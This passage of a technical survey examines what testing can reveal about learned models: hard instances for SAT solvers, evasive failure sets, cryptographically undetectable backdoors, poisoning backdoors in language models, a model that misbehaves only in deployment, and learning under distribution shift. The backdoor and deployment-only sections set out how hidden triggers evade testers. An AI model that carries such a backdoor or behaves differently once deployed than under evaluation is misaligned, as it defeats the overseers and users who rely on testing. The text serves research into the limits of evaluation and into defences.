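The search can find contradictions among A's answers. The formula "(p or q) and (not p or not q)" is satisfiable, because it is true when exactly one of p and q is true. Setting p to true reduces it to "not q", and setting p to false reduces it to "q". If A answers "yes" for the whole formula but "no" for both reduced formulas, at least one of the three answers is wrong. The search can also end with an assignment that doesn't satisfy the formula, which means that A answered "yes" for a formula that had no variables left and was false.

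S answers "yes" only after checking that an assignment satisfies the formula, so it can fail only by missing a satisfiable formula. If P ≠ NP, it must do so at infinitely many formula lengths n. When S misses a satisfiable formula of length n, that formula and an assignment that satisfies it are a short proof of the failure. Anyone can check the proof efficiently by testing the assignment and running S on the formula. Because SAT is NP-complete, the tester can therefore translate the statement "S misses some satisfiable formula of length n" into a formula F that is satisfiable exactly when the statement is true.

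The tester then runs S on F itself. If S does fail at length n, F is satisfiable, and one of three things happens:

- A answers "no" for F. That answer is wrong, so F is a failing input.
- A contradicts itself while S is searching. The tester gets up to three formulas, and A is wrong about at least one of them.
- S finds an assignment that satisfies F. This assignment spells out a satisfiable formula x that S cannot solve. The tester runs S on x, and A must either wrongly answer "no" for x or contradict itself.

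The tester ends up with at most three candidates, and A fails on at least one of them. The search takes more steps than running A does, but still only polynomially many. If A takes about n^a steps, the length of F is polynomial in n^a, and A has to process F too, so the whole procedure takes about n^(d·a²) steps for some constant d.

### How often the algorithm errs

Picking one of the three candidates at random would make A err at least a third of the time. But Gutfreund and colleagues also want every formula from the sampler to have exactly the requested length, and the candidates come in two lengths, n and the length of F. Their sampler therefore combines the candidates from two runs and picks one of up to six formulas, so A errs with probability at least 1/6 at infinitely many lengths.

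A stronger version also holds. At least one of the six fixed rules ("always output the first candidate", "always output the second candidate" and so on) produces a failing formula at infinitely many lengths with certainty, not just with probability 1/6. We can't tell from the argument which rule it is.

For an algorithm that tosses coins, Gutfreund and colleagues take the majority answer over many runs and apply the same procedure with the coin tosses fixed. Their lower bound on the error rate is 3/100, assuming that no efficient randomised algorithm solves SAT. In *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* (2011), Vereshchagin observed that the same construction gives almost 1/6 if the lengths of the formulas may vary, because the sampler picks the right candidate a third of the time and the algorithm then errs on it at least about half the time.

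Vereshchagin raised this to almost 1/3 by choosing unevenly among the candidates. If A gives its majority answer on some candidate less than two thirds of the time, the sampler outputs that candidate, because A then errs on it at least about a third of the time whichever answer is correct. Otherwise, the sampler more often picks candidates where A's answers vary more. For example, suppose A gives its majority answer 100% of the time on one candidate and 75% of the time on the other two. If the sampler picks them 20%, 40% and 40% of the time, respectively, A errs at least 40% of the time, whichever majority answer is wrong.

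No general bound can exceed 1/2, because an algorithm that only tosses a coin is right half the time. Vereshchagin left open whether the bound can be raised from 1/3 to 1/2. Coin tossing does not help an algorithm that must produce a satisfying assignment, and for every such algorithm there is a sampler that produces inputs on which it almost always fails.

### A new distribution for each algorithm

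Proving that a single distribution is hard for every algorithm would rule out Heuristica, but Gutfreund and colleagues proved only that each algorithm has some distribution that is hard for it. Their sampler runs the algorithm it is meant to defeat, so it needs more time than that algorithm, and they doubt that this technique can settle whether a single distribution is hard for all algorithms.

The theorem therefore doesn't give a fixed test set. A developer who receives the three candidates can store the right answers in a table, and the new version will pass. The tester can then run the procedure on the new version to get new candidates, and this can repeat forever.

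The theorem does rule out a world that Gutfreund and colleagues call Super-Heuristica. There, an NP-complete problem such as SAT would still be hard in the worst case, but a single algorithm would do well on it under every samplable distribution, whereas in Heuristica each distribution may need its own algorithm. By the theorem, a single algorithm can have a sufficiently strong average-case guarantee under all these distributions only if some efficient algorithm solves the problem on every input.

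A fixed hard distribution exists if the sampler may take slightly more than polynomial time. The sampler picks one of the first few programs on a list of all programs, runs it for, say, n^(log n) steps, and outputs the result. For any algorithm, some program on the list generates inputs that defeat it, and once n is large enough, the sampler may pick that program. The guaranteed error rate shrinks towards zero as the sampler picks from more programs, though the decline can be made arbitrarily slow. At n = 1,000, n^(log n) is about 10³⁰ steps, which is too many to generate a practical test set.

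The procedure requires A's code because F describes A's computation. Gutfreund and colleagues report that Albert Atserias later found a method that only queries the algorithm, but it requires the algorithm to be a small circuit.

A tester with three candidate formulas may not know which one algorithm A got wrong. If A calls a formula unsatisfiable, the tester needs a satisfying assignment to prove otherwise. Gutfreund and colleagues therefore asked for a "dream-breaker", a procedure that outputs both a formula on which A fails and an assignment that satisfies it. Dream-breakers are easy to build if one-way functions exist. The tester picks a random input, computes the function's output, and asks A to find an input that produces it. Since the tester already knows one such input, they can recognize any failure. Vereshchagin describes a later construction that assumes only that SAT is hard in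 the worst case.

### Failure sets that efficient samplers miss

The structure of SAT lets a tester use an algorithm to find that algorithm's errors, but other failure sets may lack such structure. *Samplability makes learning easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) studies sets that every efficient sampler mostly misses, which it calls evasive. A sampler can always store a few members of a set H and output those, so the definition ignores the k members that the sampler produces most often. H evades the sampler if the sampler lands in the rest of H with probability less than ε. H is evasive if it evades every sampler that is a circuit of s logic gates, for a k not much larger than s.

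Blanc and colleagues proved that large evasive sets exist by choosing H at random, including each n-bit string with a small probability δ. Any one sampler outputs at most k strings with probability 1/k or more. Each of the other strings has probability below 1/k, so the total probability of those in H stays close to its average, which is at most δ. If ε is at least 2δ, this total reaches ε with probability at most e^(−εk/6). There are only about s^O(s) circuits of size s, so if k is a large enough multiple of (s·log s)/ε, some H evades all of them.

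For example, suppose H contains about 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ strings of 200 bits, and each sampler has a million gates. Ignoring constant factors, we can set aside at most about two billion members of H for each sampler, and the sampler will output one of the remaining 10³⁰ or so less than 1% of the time.

A random set has no efficient membership test, so a tester could see a failure without recognising it. Blanc and colleagues conjecture that there are also explicit evasive sets, which have an efficient membership test and more than polynomially many members. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, anyone could turn an efficient membership test into an efficient program that samples the members almost uniformly, so no explicit set could be evasive.

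They proved the conjecture relative to a random oracle, which answers each question randomly but always gives the same answer to the same question. Their set contains the strings x for which the oracle answers "yes" to each of about n/2 questions about x. Checking a string is quick, but finding a member takes about 2^(n/2) attempts, because the answers for one string are independent of the answers for any other. Bitcoin miners solve a similar puzzle with a hash function in place of the oracle. Real hash functions are not random oracles, so this result supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it.

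Blanc and colleagues use evasive sets to study PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which a learner receives labelled examples from an unknown distribution and must correctly label most new examples from the same distribution. They constructed a task that requires exponentially many examples if the distribution can be anything, but only polynomially many if it is samplable, meaning that an efficient algorithm can generate examples from it. In this task, labels are arbitrary inside an evasive set and zero everywhere else. The learner memorises the examples it receives and answers zero for everything new. This works for samplable distributions because an efficient sampler produces only a limited number of the set's members often, and rarely produces any others.

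If a deployed system had an explicit evasive failure set, testers and attackers could recognise a failure but could not find many beyond those they already had. Blocking the known failures would then be a good defence, much as memorising is for the learner. But this protection can depend sharply on how much computing power the sampler has. Blanc and colleagues also constructed tasks that are easy to learn when circuits of size s generate the examples, but that need exponentially many examples when the circuits are larger by a factor of roughly n·log s. For inputs of n = 200 bits and circuits of s = 1 million gates, that factor is about 4,000. A defence that works against one attacker could therefore fail against another with a few thousand times the computing power.

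### Backdoors that only a key holder can use

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a particular trigger. If producing triggers requires a secret key, no one without the key can find them. The triggers still don't form an evasive set, because a small program that contains the key can sample them.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on its own sample of applications. But the company may have built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and could sell this service to applicants. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the bank may have no efficient way to find out whether the company did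 this.

One version of the backdoor works with any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The backdoored classifier changes its output when part of the input is a valid signature on the rest. Without the secret key, finding any input on which this classifier differs from the original would require forging a signature. Signature schemes exist if one-way functions do, which is the minimal assumption of cryptography. Even someone who has seen many inputs with triggers cannot make a new one without the key.

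A tester who can read the weights might notice the signature check, though they still cannot forge a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed another backdoor that stays hidden from a tester who inspects the weights. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that draws the first layer of a small network at random and trains only the output layer. The malicious trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, which look ordinary but have a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Someone who knows this direction can slightly alter any input to change its classification.

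If an efficient program could tell the backdoored networks from honest ones, someone could build a network from numbers of unknown origin and run the program on it to learn whether the numbers contain the hidden regularity. This would solve a problem at least as hard as finding approximately short vectors in an arbitrary lattice. So if that lattice problem is hard in the worst case, no efficient method can detect the backdoor, including methods that look for unusual statistics in the weights.

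Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Its security rests on the assumption that the planted clique problem is hard on average. The problem is to find a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

Such backdoors also limit what anyone can certify about robustness. Suppose a training algorithm always produced classifiers that no small change to the input could fool. With an undetectable backdoor for that algorithm, a trainer could produce a classifier that would be fooled by a small change to any input. No efficient test could tell this classifier from the robust ones.

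### Later constructions and weaker attackers

The lattice-based backdoor may be useless to its owner. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that people without the key can efficiently find changes that fool the classifier even more effectively than the backdoor does. Applicants to the bank in the example would therefore not need to buy the service, even though the bank could not detect the backdoor.

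Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction does give the key holder an advantage. It makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, so a harmful input could pass for a harmless one. It covers deep networks with whole-number inputs if the first layer compresses n numbers into m with a fixed random matrix and later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The key holder can bring the two outputs closer together than any efficient attacker without the key can, by a factor that grows roughly like 2^(n/m). In a small demonstration, they altered a picture of an ankle boot, and the network's output for the altered picture stayed much closer to its output for the original than to its output for another boot.

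This backdoor is called statistically undetectable because even unlimited computing power would hardly help a tester. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 numbers compressed into 100, the bound is 10%. A test could then flag backdoored networks at a rate up to 10 percentage points higher than honest ones, a larger gap than readers might expect from "undetectable". Honest networks of this kind contain similar pairs of inputs, but their trainers don't know any of them.

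None of these proofs covers a large language model trained in the usual way. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 proofs for backdoors that survive inspection apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. That distribution provides a baseline for what an honest network looks like, but a pre-trained model has none. The paper extends the ReLU approach to pre-trained image classifiers. Work from 2024 covers some language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical. Even the honest models in that work have to contain scrambled programs.

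Attackers who can only add examples to the training data have less power than those who control the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so poisoning cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with the training procedure and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and obtain a working copy of the rule.

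Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. But the defender must already have examples of triggers, and the theorem does not help detect a backdoor or find a first trigger.

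### A system that fails only in deployment

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) bounds what sampling can reveal and also contains a theorem based on a trapdoor one-way function f, which is hard to invert without a secret called the trapdoor. Each input is a pair (x, y) of n-bit strings, and the model misbehaves when f(y) = x. If the tester picks both strings at random, this happens with probability 2^−n. The deployment environment has the trapdoor and uses it to compute a matching y for every x, so the model misbehaves every time. In the c-fold rule, c is therefore at least 2^n.

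Srivastava concludes that no efficient tester limited to queries can tell the unsafe model from a safe one, but acknowledges that this holds only if the tester cannot compute f. Otherwise, the tester could choose any y, compute x = f(y), and trigger the failure at once.

The proof also needs the values of f to be unpredictable, and a function can be hard to invert without having this property. In RSA, the best-known trapdoor function, f raises a number to some power and takes the remainder after division by a large number. Since 1 to any power is 1, the pair (1, 1) would trigger the failure under every key. Replacing f with the signature check of Goldwasser and colleagues fixes both problems. A deployment environment with the signing key could sign every input, but a tester could not forge a signature even with the public key. Srivastava's conclusion therefore holds under the weaker assumption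 that one-way functions exist.

### When testers can expect to find failures

The theorem about SAT and the theorem about signature backdoors can apply to the same program. For example, a SAT solver might wrongly answer "no" for satisfiable formulas that carry a valid signature. The tester's formula F encodes the claim that some satisfiable formula defeats the solver's search, and a signed formula would be an example. The tester doesn't have to forge a signature, because if the solver cannot find one of its own failures, it gets F wrong, and F itself is a failing input. The tester then learns that the solver is unreliable but may learn nothing about the backdoor.

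This works because a question about a SAT solver's errors is itself a SAT problem, so a wrong answer to it is another error. A chatbot may be wrong about whether any prompt would make it give dangerous instructions, but that mistake would not itself be dangerous. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that red-teaming a chatbot will succeed, even if the red team has the weights.

Access to the code or weights helps against some flaws more than others. Gutfreund and colleagues use the code to write down F. Testers who can read the weights might notice a signature check, but they still could not produce a signed input. If the trainer has hidden the backdoor in random weights, reading them does not help an efficient tester.

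Testers also have to recognise failures. A program may be able to judge whether an output is harmful, but when nobody knows the right answer, testers can find a failing input without realising it. They can sometimes avoid this by starting from a known answer, as the dream-breaker based on a one-way function does. For example, they can insert a flaw into software and check whether the system under test finds it.

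The value of an unsuccessful search depends most on whether a flaw is accidental or planted. If it is accidental, testers and attackers face the same search problem. When a well-funded red team with access to the weights finds nothing, an attacker with a smaller budget and no access will probably struggle too, but the attacker may learn of a failure from someone else. Honest training can also leave failures that no efficient search finds, such as the pairs of inputs in compressed networks, but these do no harm unless somebody comes across one.

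Someone who holds the key to a planted backdoor doesn't need to search for inputs that trigger it. An unsuccessful search is no evidence that such a backdoor is absent, so assurance has to come from elsewhere. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers for training, or that several servers could generate them jointly. They also consider ways to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Controlling the random numbers helps only if the client can also verify that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm, and it is of little use if the client relies on the trainer to design the algorithm too.

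### Hardness assumptions can fall

Nobody has proved any of the assumptions behind these results, and in 2026 AI systems helped overturn some long-standing beliefs about hard problems. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, starting from a proof an internal Anthropic model had produced. One hypothesis was that checking whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero (3SUM) takes essentially n² steps. The other was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points (APSP) takes essentially n³ steps. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995.

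The 3SUM improvement saves about 1% of the steps on a list of a million numbers, ignoring constant factors. None of the results on evasive sets or backdoors relies on either hypothesis. Both hypotheses concern problems that already had polynomial-time algorithms, whereas cryptography needs problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve.

Attacks on cryptography itself are more relevant. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic method and that nobody expected them to. That same month, researchers at Anthropic used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) also describes a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the standard cipher. Neither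 attack affected systems in use.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography.

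| Result | Assumption | Known effect of the 2026 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Samplers that defeat any given SAT algorithm | SAT is hard in the worst case | None |
| Explicit evasive sets | A conjecture that implies P ≠ NP | None |
| Signature backdoors | One-way functions exist | HAWK is weaker, but the assumption stands |
| Backdoors in random Fourier features | Lattice problems are hard in the worst case | None from the December weaknesses, as far as is known |
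| Backdoors in random ReLU networks | Planted clique is hard on average | None known |
| Srivastava's theorem as stated | Trapdoor one-way functions exist | Particular functions may be weaker, but the assumption stands |

The entry for lattice problems is inferred from the announcement about NIST's standards, several of which rely on these problems. Anyone who depends on the lattice assumption has to assess Anthropic's lattice papers separately.

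Some failures of an assumption are easier to confirm than others. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that anyone can check a full attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. The HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. A modest speed-up, like the one for AES, is harder to check. Even a computer-verified proof helps only if experts confirm that it proves the right theorem.

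Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that AI has become good at breaking codes at an ideal time, while the world is switching to new algorithms. He makes two exceptions: AI might undermine all the hard problems, or we might live in Minicrypt, a world with one-way functions but no public-key cryptography. In Minicrypt, the lattice assumption would be false, because it implies public-key cryptography. Signature backdoors would survive there, because they need only one-way functions. Without one-way functions, signature schemes could not exist, and backdoors that rely on them would lose their protection.

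If a hardness assumption turns out to be false, a proof that relies on it to show a backdoor is undetectable no longer holds, even for models already in use. For example, an efficient algorithm for the lattice problem behind the random Fourier features backdoor could let testers find the hidden direction in old networks. Until then, they would have to keep the weights, and the backdoor would remain usable.

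## Guarantees for learned models when the inputs shift or an adversary picks them

The standard guarantee for models that learn from examples comes from PAC learning. The learner receives n examples from a training distribution D, labelled by an unknown function f, and outputs a classifier h. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, h disagrees with f on a new input from D with probability at most ε. This is an average-case guarantee, and its failure set is the set of inputs that h mislabels.

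The smallest ε that can be guaranteed depends on the class of rules the learner chooses from. The VC dimension d of a class is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. If f belongs to the class and h is a rule in the class that fits every example, ε is about d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 10 and a million examples, ε is about one error in 100,000.

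A guarantee that holds on average over D says nothing about inputs that D never produces. Suppose f answers "yes" for the numbers between some a and b, and every training input lies between 0 and 1 and has the label "yes". Then b could be 1 or 1,000. Both rules fit every training example, so no amount of data from D is enough to determine which one is right about 2. A classifier with no errors under D could be wrong on every input from a distribution D′ concentrated around 2.

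### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter trained on the email of one group of users and then adapted for a new user. They proved that for every classifier h in the class,

err′(h) ≤ err(h) + Δ + λ,

where err is the error rate under D (the old users' email) and err′ the error rate under D′ (the new user's).

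- err(h) can be estimated from labelled training data.
- Δ compares the emails. Any two rules in the class disagree on some share of the old users' email and some share of the new user's. Δ is the largest difference between these two shares over all pairs of rules. Estimating it takes emails from the new user, but no labels.
- λ compares the labels. It is the smallest value of err(g) + err′(g) that any single rule g in the class achieves. Estimating it takes labels from the new user, because it depends on what that user considers spam.

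Training data alone therefore reveal only err(h).

To prove the bound, let g be the rule that achieves λ. On the new user's email, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree. They disagree on that email at most Δ more often than on the old users' email, where they disagree at most err(h) + err(g) of the time. Adding these rates gives the bound.

Suppose the new user receives the same mix of email as the old users but considers newsletters spam, while the old users don't. If newsletters make up 30% of the mail, a filter that is perfect for the old users is wrong 30% of the time for the new one. Here err(h) and Δ are both zero, and λ accounts for the whole error. Stavropoulos notes in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) that estimating λ generally requires labels from D′, and that some dependence on λ is unavoidable in the worst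 case.

Δ is easier to estimate than the total variation distance because it is defined only over sets of inputs on which two rules in the class disagree, but estimating it still takes a lot of data. For a class with VC dimension 100 and a million unlabelled emails from each side, the allowance for sampling error adds more than 20 percentage points to the bound. The VC dimension of a neural network usually grows with its number of weights, so for large networks the allowance exceeds 100 percentage points.

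The bound is also useless against an adversary who always sends one failing input. Suppose f is in the class, so that λ = 0. Then h and f disagree on all of the adversary's inputs but on only a fraction err(h) of the training inputs, so Δ is at least 1 − err(h). The bound then allows an error rate of 100%, as the c-fold rule does.

Stavropoulos found a way to tighten the bound when no rule fits the training labels perfectly. Ordinary training looks for the rule with the lowest training error, and that error appears in the bound. Stavropoulos instead trains h so that, for every rule g in the class, h disagrees with g at most slightly more often than the training labels do. The bound then no longer includes the training error, but it still includes the unknown λ, along with a version of Δ for the chosen h and a small constant. With a training error of 5%, a Δ of 2% and a λ of 11%, the bound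 falls from 18% to 13%.

### When failures exist but are hard to find

Research on robustness often assumes that an adversary can change an input only by a limited amount. Here the adversary has a budget of b bits, and we assume that changing that few bits does not alter the right answer. A classifier's adversarial risk is the probability that an input drawn from D can be turned into one the classifier gets wrong by changing at most b bits. When b = 0, this is the ordinary error rate.

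Adversarial risk can be close to 100% even when the error rate is tiny. Suppose inputs are uniformly random strings of 10,000 bits and a classifier fails on one in a million. By a standard concentration inequality, at least 99% of all strings are within 415 bit flips of a failure, about 4% of their length. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) cite several such proofs for simple distributions, but point out that these don't settle whether the same holds for images or speech, whose distributions nobody can describe precisely.

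These proofs show that failures exist nearby, and an adversary still has to find them. Garg and colleagues asked whether that search could be infeasible, and built learning problems where it is. They start with any task and any classifier h that is accurate but easy to fool with small changes. Then they change the task so that each input has three parts:

1. the original input x;
2. a short digital signature on x, made with a new secret key that is then thrown away;
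3. the matching public key, stored in an error-correcting code so that anyone can still recover it after many of its bits have changed.

The new classifier recovers the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it outputs h(x). Otherwise it reports tampering and gives no label.

To fool this classifier, an adversary must replace x with some x′ that h gets wrong and supply a valid signature on x′. Signing would be easy if the adversary could replace the public key with its own, but the code ensures that this requires more bit changes than the budget allows. The adversary therefore has to forge a signature, which no efficient program can do if the scheme is secure. An adversary with unlimited computing power can find a valid signature by trying every possible one.

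For example, suppose the code can correct 1,000 changed bits, a signature has 512 bits, and changing 5 bits of x is enough to fool h. An adversary with unlimited computing power needs to change at most 517 bits, while an efficient one almost never succeeds by changing up to 1,000 unless h was already wrong about x. The classifier contains no secrets, so reading its source code doesn't help the adversary.

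This construction counts a report of tampering as a success for the defender. An adversary can usually force such a report by flipping a single bit of the signature, which makes the classifier useless even though it doesn't give a wrong answer. Garg and colleagues also give a construction that always outputs a label, but it works only for an artificial task. In this task, an input has the label 1 if it carries valid signatures and 0 if it carries random strings in their place. Each signature or string appears many times, and the classifier outputs 1 if any copy is valid. The adversary can't turn a 1 into a 0 without spoiling every copy, which exceeds its budget of changes, or turn a 0 into a 1 without forging a signature.

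### Why the gap requires hard problems

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. If unlimited adversaries can fool a classifier noticeably more often than efficient ones can, and efficient programs can train the classifier, draw examples and check whether two inputs are close, then NP is hard on average.

The proof uses a program that trains the classifier, draws an example, and writes a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some nearby input fools the classifier. Any satisfying assignment encodes such an input. If unlimited adversaries succeed 60% of the time and efficient ones at most 10%, then 60% of the formulas are satisfiable, but no efficient program can find satisfying assignments for more than 10% of them.

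To widen the gap, the program combines many formulas into one that is satisfied only by solving at least 35% of them. The combined formula is almost always satisfiable, but efficient programs sometimes fail to solve it. Requiring solutions to many such combined formulas at once reduces these programs' chance of success to almost zero.

In Heuristica, where NP is easy on average, an efficient adversary would therefore find nearby failures about as often as they exist. A defence that relies on the attacker's limited computing power works only if we don't live in Heuristica. The construction with signatures needs a stronger assumption, that one-way functions exist. The converse doesn't provide one-way functions, because the program that generates the formulas doesn't generate their solutions too. Garg and colleagues left open whether a gap between how often failures exist and how often an efficient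 adversary finds them implies one-way functions. It is therefore unclear whether such a gap could exist in Pessiland, which has no one-way functions.

### Why signatures don't protect ordinary models

The construction works because its designers decided what the inputs look like. A photograph or a prompt doesn't come with a signature from someone the defender trusts. If the sender signs it, the adversary can sign a harmful prompt. The theorem assumes that the adversary starts from an input drawn from D and changes a limited number of bits, so it doesn't cover this case, where a chatbot user can write any prompt.

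A valid signature shows only that nobody has changed the input since it was signed, not that the classifier is right about it. The scheme could suit a system whose inputs all come from trusted sensors that sign their readings, but even there, an attacker could put a misleading object in front of the sensor.

Garg and colleagues left open whether natural tasks such as image classification could have a similar gap without added signatures. They also mention a contrary result for some simple distributions, including the random strings in the example above. If the parts of an input are independent of each other and distance is the number of parts changed, an efficient adversary can find nearby failures by changing only a small share of the parts.

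### When training cannot find a robust classifier

Computational hardness can also hurt the defender. Sébastien Bubeck, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn argued in 2018 that a robust classifier may exist for a task but be infeasible to compute. Garg and colleagues credit them, along with Akshay Degwekar and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, with a strong version of this claim: if one-way functions exist, there is a learning problem for which every polynomial-time learner produces a classifier that small changes can fool on almost every input. Collecting more data would not help, because the result holds however many examples the learner reads within polynomial time.

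A developer whose model keeps failing under small changes to its inputs can't conclude that robustness is impossible for the task, because there may be a robust set of weights that no feasible training procedure would find.

Garg and colleagues combine the two uses of hardness by adding signatures to such a problem. They obtain a task for which every efficient learner produces a classifier that an adversary with unlimited computation can fool, although there is a classifier that no efficient adversary can fool.

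### Refusing individual inputs

A learner that must answer every input has no protection against an adversary who finds one error and repeats it. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the learner refuse some inputs, and also let it see the test inputs, without labels, before it decides which to refuse. They call this PQ learning, after their names for the training distribution (P) and the test distribution (Q), which are D and D′ here. The learner outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it is willing to label. With high probability, it must satisfy

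Pr[x is outside S] under D + Pr[x is in S and h(x) is wrong] under D′ ≤ ε.

The definition limits refusals under the old distribution and errors under the new one, D′. It can't set a fixed limit on refusals under D′, because the learner may have to refuse every new input if none of them resembles the training data. The c-fold rule still limits refusals of more familiar inputs, as it does for errorless algorithms.

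Their algorithm, Rejectron, works by looking for rivals to its own classifier:

1. Choose a rule h in the class that fits the training labels.
2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, not counting those already refused.
3. If there is one, refuse every input on which the two rules disagree, and repeat step 2. Otherwise stop.

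Each round refuses more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. If f is in the class, it is a possible rival, so the algorithm can't stop while h is wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs it would label. The algorithm also never refuses a training input, so it rarely refuses new inputs from D.

This works even if the adversary knows f, h, the training data and the algorithm, has unlimited computing power, and chooses every test input individually. The adversary's only disadvantage is that the learner chooses S after the adversary has chosen the inputs. Repeating a failing input many times then backfires, because another classifier that disagrees with h on that input will disagree with it on a large share of the test set.

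The guarantee is still too weak to rule out rare, serious failures. With d = 10, a million training examples and a million test inputs, the limits on errors and on refusals of ordinary inputs are both about 2%, so an adversary could cause about 20,000 wrong answers. Lowering the error limit to 0.1% raises the refusal limit to about 42%.

More data helps only slowly, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes the number of labelled examples must grow like d/ε², compared with d/ε in ordinary learning. For d = 10 and an error of one in a million, that means about 10¹³ examples instead of 10⁷, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs under both distributions, no learner can guarantee that errors and refusals will both stay below √(η/8), which is about 3.5% when η is 1%.

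In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues also trained classifiers on eight handwritten lowercase letters. They simulated an adversary who found one misclassified image of each letter and submitted 3,000 barely altered copies. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides what to refuse without seeing the test inputs, had a 77% error rate on this test set, although it had done well when the unfamiliar inputs were capital letters. A simple alternative was to train a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and refuse whatever clearly came from the test set. With a suitable threshold, this kept both errors and refusals of ordinary letters low.

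### Refusing a whole test set

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule in a class, a problem that is NP-hard even for some very simple classes. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) looked for efficient algorithms by allowing a cruder kind of refusal. In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the learner again receives labelled examples from D and unlabelled inputs from D′. It must either reject the entire test set or output a classifier whose error under D′ is at most ε. If D′ equals D, it must accept with high probability. If no rule fits both distributions perfectly, the error bound may also include a multiple of λ.

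Checking whether D′ equals D can take a number of samples exponential in the number of input coordinates. TDS learners avoid this by checking only features that matter to the class of rules. One method compares the averages of all products of up to k coordinates under the two distributions, and rejects if any pair of averages differs too much. With 100 coordinates and k = 4, this means comparing about 4.6 million pairs. If all the pairs are close enough, the learner fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses its sign as the classifier.

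This works for rules that have one low-degree polynomial never above them and another never below them, with a small average squared gap between the two under D. The squared difference between two low-degree polynomials is also a low-degree polynomial, so its average stays nearly the same when the averages of the products match. A good fit on the training data therefore carries over to the test set.

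The method covers decision trees, shallow formulas and halfspaces (rules that compare a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold). It makes no assumption about D′, but D must be a known, well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian or the uniform distribution over bit strings.

Some classes are much harder to learn with the TDS guarantee than without it. One example is monotone functions, where switching an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the answer from "yes" to "no". Ordinary learning of these functions takes about 2^√d time, where d is now the number of input bits. Klivans and colleagues proved that TDS learning takes 2^Ω(d) time, or at least 2 to the power of some constant times d. At d = 100, ignoring constants, ordinary learning takes about a thousand steps and TDS learning takes about 10³⁰.

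The basic definition of TDS learning guarantees acceptance only when the training and test distributions are identical, so a learner may reject a million test inputs because of a harmless change in a few of them. An adversary who controls a small share of the traffic could exploit this to shut the system down. "Tolerant" versions of TDS learning address the problem by requiring the learner to accept whenever the total variation distance between the two distributions is small.

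### Results from 2025 and 2026

The early TDS algorithms covered only yes-or-no labels. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to predicting numbers, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units (which map their input to a fixed range). The training inputs must be bounded and satisfy a technical condition on their spread, and the networks are far simpler than a language model.

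Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that PQ learning and TDS learning are equally hard if D can be any distribution, although PQ learning looks much harder because it has to judge every input separately. A TDS learner that rejects has distinguished the training and test distributions using m samples, so some test must distinguish them from a single input, with an advantage of roughly 1/m over guessing. The proof combines a series of these weak tests to divide the inputs into regions. The resulting PQ learner refuses to classify inputs in regions that contain almost only test inputs, and elsewhere uses the classifiers from the runs in which the TDS learner accepted.

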